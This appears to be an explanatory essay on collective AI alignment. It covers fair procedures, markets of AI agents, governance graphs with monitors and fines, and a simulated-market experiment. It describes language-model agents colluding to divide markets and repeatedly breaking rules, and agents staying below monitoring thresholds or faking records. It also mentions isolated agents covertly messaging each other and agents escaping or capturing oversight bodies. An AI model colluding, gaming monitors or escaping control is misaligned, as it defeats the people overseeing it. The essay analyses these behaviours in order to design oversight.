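The question about pressure comes from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure often becomes less useful once people aim at it. For example, if a ministry rewards a court for keeping its queue short, the court can reject claims without reading them.

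### A fair procedure instead of an agreed outcome

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six possible targets: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (what they actually choose), ideal preferences (roughly, what they would choose if well informed and thinking clearly), interests and values. Because people's moral beliefs vary widely, Gabriel argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their differences, rather than the true moral principles.

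*A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) argues that the right target for alignment is whatever principles a fair process produces. This is meant to replace two common answers, that AI should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling object that neither gives enough guidance when an AI system affects several parties, and that neither adequately addresses the need to justify the system to everyone it affects.

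The flooded court example shows both problems. A claimant wants a chatbot to write a very long appeal, while the people further back in the queue want a short one. Telling the chatbot to be helpful and harmless doesn't settle how much delay counts as harm, and it gives the people in the queue no reason to accept the result. On the fair-process account, everyone affected would first agree on a rule, such as a ten-page limit. A chatbot that kept to the limit would then be aligned even if its user wanted 4,000 pages.

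Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for a single correct set of values, but objects that it moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. Suppose 40 claimants want to send long appeals and 60 people are waiting behind them. A limit on length would benefit each person waiting by 1 and harm each claimant by 2. A majority vote would adopt the limit by 60 to 40. A vote weighted by each person's gain or loss would reject it by 80 to 60. If everyone had a veto, the existing rule would stay, whatever it was.

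People also disagree about how a fair process should treat claims of unequal strength. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk, argues for some randomness in algorithmic decisions, drawing on philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Suppose a court can hear only one of two urgent cases today, and one claim is three times as strong as the other. If an algorithm always picks the stronger claim, the weaker one counts for nothing. A lottery could give them chances of 75% and 25%, but the court would sometimes hear the weaker case, which many people would consider unfair.

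People who disagree about an outcome can sometimes agree on a procedure for deciding it, and outsiders can check whether officials heard everyone affected and published their reasons. A legislature or an AI developer can adopt such a procedure, though no body has the authority to do so for the whole world. The procedure can also be manipulated. If AI agents can write thousands of submissions to a public consultation, whoever runs the most agents may seem to speak for the public.

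### Patchwork AGI and the rules of a market

A procedure for choosing rules needs options to choose between. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a set of rules for markets in which AI agents trade and work together. The paper starts from the patchwork AGI hypothesis, which holds that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task people routinely do) may first appear in a network of specialised agents, none of which is general by itself.

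In one example, an agent has to produce a financial report that it could not write alone. It asks a second agent to find news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends, then combines the results. Businesses have a reason to build such networks because the most capable model is too expensive to use for most tasks. Shared communication standards make it easy for agents to find one another. General ability could emerge across the network slowly, or suddenly when somebody introduces a program that is better at dividing up the work.

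Such a system might have no launch date and no single developer to test it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, across a wide range of subjects. People doing narrow tasks for the agents could be part of the network too.

The hypothesis relies partly on the gaps in individual models' skills. In 2025 most models could not reliably finish software tasks that take a person more than about three hours. The best models now often finish tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so it has become more likely that a single system will be general first. The argument about cost still stands, and Tomašev and colleagues intend their defences for groups of AGIs as well. The defences come in four layers:

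| Layer | Example | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Agents pay a fee for adding repetitive text to a shared database | The harm may be hard to price |
| Baseline agent safety | An agent must resist malicious instructions and stop on request before it may trade | Agents that are safe alone may do harm together |
| Monitoring and oversight | Software looks for groups of agents whose joint abilities suddenly grow | Agents may stay just below a known threshold |
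| Regulation | Riskier agents pay more for insurance | Agents may move to countries with looser rules |

The database fee is a Pigouvian tax, like the charge of 18 in the ten-firm example. Repetitive text makes searches slower and less accurate for every other agent, so an agent whose text is 95% the same as existing entries would pay a high fee, and one with new, verifiable information would pay little. Agents taking on high-stakes work would also leave a deposit, which they would lose if an independent overseer found they had acted maliciously or negligently. Safety checks take time and money, so safer agents could lose customers to reckless ones. To offset this, the market would certify the safer agents, which might lead customers to pay more for them.

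Tomašev and colleagues suggest that such a market may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe transactions more easily than a model's internal reasoning. That holds only if agents stay inside the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated, yet they found a way to leave each other messages. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a market is useful because it can affect the outside world, and that every connection that lets it do so is also a possible way out for agents.

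### How a governance graph works

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, turn this general plan into a specific mechanism. A governance graph is a public diagram of the standings an AI agent can have and of what moves it from one to another. In the version with four standings, it works like this:

1. The rule-setters publish a manifest, a file that both people and machines can read. It lists who must do what, what counts as evidence of a violation and what penalty follows.
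2. Every agent starts as "active", with full permissions.
3. A monitoring program called the Oracle reads records such as prices and messages, and looks for the evidence described in the manifest.
4. If it finds a violation, a program called the Controller changes the agent's standing from "active" to "warning". Further violations lead to "fined" and then "suspended".
5. An agent that complies for long enough, or earns credits for good conduct, becomes "active" again.
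6. A permanent log records each change and the reason for it.

The penalties distinguish this from instructions in a prompt. Pierucci and colleagues borrow a distinction from the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom, in which a norm is a statement of what people must do, and a rule adds an "or else", a penalty for not doing it. An AI told not to collude may ignore the norm when colluding would serve its goal. But an AI that cares only about profit will comply if the penalty is larger than the gain.

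The Oracle will miss some violations, so the penalty has to be larger still. If *p* is the chance that a violation leads to a penalty, *S* the size of the penalty and *g* the gain from the violation, the condition for deterrence is

*pS* ≥ *g*.

In the ten-firm example, a firm gains 8 by dropping its check-ins. If the Oracle detects this 40% of the time, the fine must be at least 20. The AI's motives don't matter as long as it wants the money, but a fine will not deter an agent that wants something else, such as the answers to a test.

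### Testing the graph on a simulated market

In a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a governance graph on AI agents that ran competing firms. They used a Cournot market, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. They wanted to know whether two firms that could both make the same two goods would divide the market, with each taking over one good. They based the set-up on a study by Lin and colleagues, in which the price of a good was 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* is the total amount produced. Each firm could make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50.

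If each firm independently chooses its most profitable amounts, it makes about 47 units of its cheaper good and 27 of the other. Both goods then sell for about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If the firms divide the market perfectly, each makes 60 units of its cheaper good and none of the other. Both prices rise to 70, and each firm earns 1,800.

The experiment had three conditions. In one, the agents had instructions to maximise profit and no rules against collusion. In another, their prompts also banned collusion and market division. In the third, a governance graph imposed warnings, fines and suspensions, and every round the agents read a notice about their standing and how to improve it. Fines started at 35% of a firm's profit for the round and rose to 75% and then 100%.

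Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash), paired with themselves and with each other. There were 90 runs per condition. They scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), according to how far the firms specialised and how far one firm dominated each good, compared with independent choices:

| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
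|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The governance graph lowered the average score for all six pairings. The written ban made little difference overall, but the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with two copies of GPT-5 Mini.

The result is strong evidence that penalties change what these agents do, but weaker evidence that they prevented harm, because the Oracle monitored specialisation and dominance, which the researchers also used to score collusion. Firms could improve their score by avoiding whatever brought fines, even if buyers gained nothing.

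Specialisation can benefit buyers, since each firm is better at making one of the goods. In Lin and colleagues' study, firms often made about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. That puts 85 units of each good on the market at a price of 57.50, below the price of about 63 when firms choose independently. A fairer test would compare prices as well as market shares.

The agents also kept breaking the rules. The Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, with at least one penalty in 81 of the 90 runs. On a profit of 1,800, the lowest fine of 35% would take 630, more than the 356 a firm could gain from a perfect division. That should deter a firm that expects to be fined in more than about 56% of rounds. The agents may have needed to experience fines before taking them into account. The notices could also have helped by telling the agents what to change, and a condition with notices but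 no fines would show how much.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that a test with two firms is narrow and that agents may learn to exploit fixed thresholds. Overall, rules of interaction do well on measurement and action. They can't resolve disagreements about what to forbid, and nobody has yet tested them against agents that work hard to evade them.

### Cooperation that lasts

Pierucci and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty keeps agents from leaving a good arrangement one at a time. The proof doesn't show that agents who start in a bad arrangement will ever reach the good one. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) treat reaching the good arrangement as the central problem. They define cooperation as the process by which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones. It can include competition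 if that leads to good results.

In one hypothetical case, three AI reservation systems in San Francisco make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and pricing software treats the bookings as real demand. By the end of the evening, restaurants that are officially full have empty tables, and hundreds of people can't get dinner, although each system has done its job.

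Suppose a phantom booking gains a system 1 when the other two are honest and 5 when they cheat, because an honest system would then get hardly any tables. With a fine of 2, universal honesty is an equilibrium, since cheating would gain a system 1 and cost it 2. Universal cheating is also an equilibrium, since a system that became honest would lose 5 and save only 2. The same rule can therefore produce good or bad results depending on where the systems start. To move them from cheating to honesty, the city could raise the fine above 5 until all three were honest and then lower it again, or get them all to change at once.

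Trivedi and colleagues call AI research "solipsistic" when it treats the world as unresponsive to the AI. For example, a developer might test a reservation system on last year's bookings. Phantom bookings work well in that test because restaurants had not yet begun to overbook. An ordinary test presents the same situations whatever the system's policy is. Trivedi and colleagues want dynamic tests, in which the situations change as others adapt to the policy. They report that no existing method meets all their requirements, which include opponents that adapt strategically and scores that researchers can compare between systems.

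Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a highly intelligent AI could not predict how everyone will respond, because its release creates situations with no precedent, people change their behaviour when they know a system is predicting it, and there are too many combinations of responses to calculate. They add that even perfect predictions would not give an AI the right to impose a result on people who had no chance to contest it.

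Trivedi and colleagues argue that competition favours cooperative systems only if partners meet repeatedly, can recognise one another and can punish cheats. They are responding to others who expect this to happen without any special effort. AI agents often deal with strangers or through intermediaries, and a company can retrain or rename an agent with a bad reputation. The registered identities in Tomašev and colleagues' market would remove part of this obstacle.

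A harder objection is that a single well-aligned AI would be safer than many interacting ones, which can race, collude or reach a deadlock. Trivedi and colleagues accept that spreading ability among many systems guarantees nothing, but reply that even a single AI would have to deal with people, institutions and other software, so its designers would only postpone the problem. This is a good reason to test AI systems among others that adapt, but it doesn't show that one system would do worse than many.

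Lasting cooperation is an incomplete target because someone has to decide which equilibria are good. Restaurants and diners might both want to end phantom bookings but disagree about who should pay for missed reservations. The advantage of this target is that an arrangement counts as a success only if it lasts while everyone adapts to it.

### Aligning institutions with richer accounts of value

One way to decide which arrangements are good is to learn more about what people value. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes aligning AI systems and the institutions around them with people's values at the same time. Aligning only the AI isn't enough, because the AI may faithfully serve an institution that pursues the wrong thing.

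They describe how a value can get lost on its way through a company. A person joins a social network looking for meaningful connection. The recommendation system records only how much the person engages with posts, managers look at daily users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Someone who can't stop scrolling counts as a success on all these measures, even if they feel lonelier.

Edelman and colleagues think the usual ways of representing values contribute to this. A preference ranking records that someone chose to keep scrolling, but not whether they did it from interest, habit or addiction. Written principles can express more but are often too vague. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction to "be helpful" could mean giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind them.

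Their alternative is thick models of value, which restrict what can count as a value without choosing between values, much as grammar restricts what can count as a sentence. A model might require that a value be part of living well and not just a means to something else, which would exclude acquiring wealth. It might also require people who change their values to show how the new value improves on the old one. If honesty conflicts with tact, for instance, respect for the other person might explain when each should come first.

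In one early application, Klingefjord and colleagues had a language model interview people about how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Participants were asked what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply, such as whether their words were kind or supportive. People on opposite sides of the abortion debate might share such concerns, whereas asking for preferences would have divided them over what she should do, and asking for principles might have produced slogans such as "pro-choice" and "pro-life". Agreeing on kindness still does not settle what the law should be.

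Thick models could also help with a problem that Großmann calls performative target shift, in which AI systems change the values that people judge them by. If people talk to chatbots so much that they come to prefer chatbots to friends, a ranking of preferences would record only the new preference. Evaluating the change with a thick model would mean checking whether they had good reasons for it and would endorse it on reflection. This check helps only if the chatbots have not also shaped how people reflect.

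This target also gives a great deal of power to whoever decides what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues mention "Abolish the Police" and "Family Values" as slogans that may express loyalty to a group more than a personal value, but people who use those words might insist that they mean them. Another weakness is that knowing people's values better doesn't by itself change anyone's incentives. The directors in the ten-firm example already know that they would all prefer to keep their check-ins. Edelman and colleagues also want to redesign markets and regulation, but they acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

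### The power to notice and correct bad outcomes

People may find it easier to agree on protecting their ability to correct mistakes than on what a good society would look like. Trivedi and colleagues and Großmann both support versions of this more modest target. It resembles the idea of a corrigible market, but it also requires that the people affected can find out that something is wrong.

People can lose the ability to oversee AI without anyone taking it away. Trivedi and colleagues imagine hospitals where AI helps to read every scan. Junior radiologists learn from its annotations, and senior ones get out of practice, so both begin to miss the errors that the AI misses. They confirm its suggestions, and it learns from those confirmations. People are still formally in charge, but they can no longer tell when to overrule the AI.

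Misleading data can also hide a problem. Großmann cites a study of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues. When software sends more police to a district, they observe more crime there, and the software then sends even more officers. This can happen even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. To notice the error, a city would need information that doesn't depend on where the police are, such as a survey of crime victims.

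We can directly measure people's power to correct mistakes. A hospital could plant 100 errors in the AI's readings, with safeguards to protect patients. Suppose radiologists notice 60 of them, have the authority to overrule the AI in 50 of those cases, and do so in time in 40. If they overrule it in time in only 20 cases the following year, their power to correct the AI has halved, even if the hospital's diagnoses have become more accurate overall. Regular practice without AI might restore it. The hospital could inflate its score by warning staff about the test, so an outside body should run it.

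Großmann recommends monitoring how AI affects society after release instead of relying on a single certificate before it. For example, when AI agents begin to overwhelm a public service, he wants AI developers and the institution running the service to work out a response together. He also wants those who deploy agents or give them resources to remain identifiable, so that someone is accountable for the results.

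This target leaves open what people should correct. A majority could use its power to harm a minority, and people who profit from a bad outcome will resist correcting it. Corrections can also come too late to prevent irreversible harm. Preserving the ability to correct mistakes is therefore a minimum that the other targets can build on.

### Whether collective alignment only moves the problem

Großmann also raises an objection that applies to all attempts to align groups. Suppose developers justify releasing a model by showing that it is aligned. That justification holds only if the model stays aligned when it interacts with others, so it fails if the group has to be aligned separately. The group will then interact with companies, courts and other groups, which raises the same question about the larger system. In Großmann's view, alignment has to be established again at each level, so extending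 it to groups shifts the problem without solving it.

Pierucci and colleagues offer one reply, although they do not address Großmann directly. They argue that a set of rules is much easier to check than a population of agents. Verifying 1,000 agents would require examining each agent and all 499,500 pairs, because two agents that behave well alone may misbehave together. With a governance graph, one can check the graph once and then keep track of 1,000 standings. Adding agents increases the monitoring work but doesn't require anyone to check the rules again.

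Whether a penalty is large enough depends on what the agents can do, so this claim is too strong. In the ten-firm example, a fine of 20 with a 40% chance of detection just offsets the gain of 8. Suppose a new AI system learns to fake the records of check-ins, and detection falls to 20%. The expected fine is then only 4, so all ten firms will drop their check-ins even though the rules haven't changed. Somebody would have to recheck the rules whenever agents became more capable or found new ways to profit.

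Still, moving a problem can be worthwhile if that makes it easier to deal with. Anyone can read a page of rules, argue about it and propose an amendment, whereas a model's motives are hard to read from its billions of parameters. AI agents and the body that writes their rules may also need different properties. An agent might have to follow the rules, while the body has to listen to the people affected and correct its mistakes.

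Systems can check one another, so checks don't have to continue upwards forever. In many democracies, a legislature makes laws, courts review them, and voters can replace the legislature. None of them has to be perfectly aligned for mistakes to come to light. This can still fail if they all share a mistake or the same people control them all.

Neither these replies nor Großmann's own recommendations provide the guarantee he says is missing. He approves of McKinlay and colleagues' definition of alignment as "an ongoing process" between people and AI agents. Someone who accepts that definition can regard collective alignment as work that never ends, and the objection then applies only to people who expect to finish it.

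### Who sets the rules

How good a governance graph is depends on who writes its manifest. Pierucci and colleagues say system-level alignment aims to make agents behave "according to the preferences of the human modellers", which leaves out the people the agents affect. If the ten firms wrote the manifest themselves, they might require check-ins so elaborate that no new competitor could afford them, and the Controller would enforce that requirement like any other.

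Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger. Their market needs a central body to register agents, run the monitoring and halt trading in an emergency. If powerful people or a patchwork AGI captured that body, they could disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. Spreading authority makes capture harder, but it may slow emergency responses.

They suggest that several independent bodies should have the power to investigate and intervene. They also mention "regulatory markets", in which a government sets the safety goals and licensed private companies compete to certify that agents meet them. Competition may make inspections cheaper, but if AI companies can choose their own inspectors, they may choose the most lenient. The government would have to check the inspectors' work and withdraw licences. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a working paper from a blockchain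 organisation, proposes that separate bodies write the rules, carry out the work and judge the results.

A public manifest and a permanent log would help keep rule-setters accountable, because outsiders could see what the rules were and how officials had applied them. They could show, for example, that a rule had excluded every new competitor. But outsiders can only use the log to check whether officials followed the rules, and bad rules may need changing. People therefore also need ways to challenge a penalty before an independent judge, propose amendments and remove the rule-setters. Trivedi and colleagues add that open procedures let people contribute information that nobody else has. For example, claimants know why their appeals are long, which the ministry may not know.

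### Which targets fit together

Some of the researchers evidently consider these approaches compatible. Gabriel also co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment*, and Matija Franklin worked on both that paper and *Distributional AGI Safety*. In the flooded court, several of the targets could be combined. Claimants, judges and the public could agree on a page limit through a fair procedure. A governance graph could enforce it by warning, and then fining, chatbot companies whose drafts were too long. Clerks and claimants could check whether people with complicated cases had begun to lose appeals they should have won, and have the limit changed if so. The result would be lasting cooperation, if the arrangement survived the companies' attempts to get round it.

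The targets conflict when one requires secrecy and another requires openness. Tomašev and colleagues want to hide what triggers an intervention, so that agents can't stay just below the threshold for it. Pierucci and colleagues want the triggers to be public, and Gabriel's account requires a justification that everyone affected can examine. Tax authorities manage a similar conflict by publishing the law and the penalties but not whom they will audit. A market for AI agents could do the same, and publish its detection methods only after replacing them.

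Fair procedures and thick models of value differ in whose views they count. A procedure can take people's stated demands as they are, while a thick model filters out those that don't qualify as values. Filtering might remove the effects of manipulation, but also sincere opinions that the model's designers find crude. One compromise would be to use thick models to inform a public debate, then decide by a vote that counts everyone's choice, whatever their reasons.

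Speed causes another conflict. Edelman and colleagues worry that democratic institutions take years to respond to technology that changes much faster, and they imagine AI agents that negotiate public rules on people's behalf in real time. This could make institutions more responsive, but if people stop negotiating for themselves, they may lose the ability to tell when their agents are wrong, as the radiologists did. People could let the agents make decisions that are easy to reverse, then review a sample of the results. A slower human process would be safer for decisions that are hard to undo, such as closing the last office where people can file a claim without AI.
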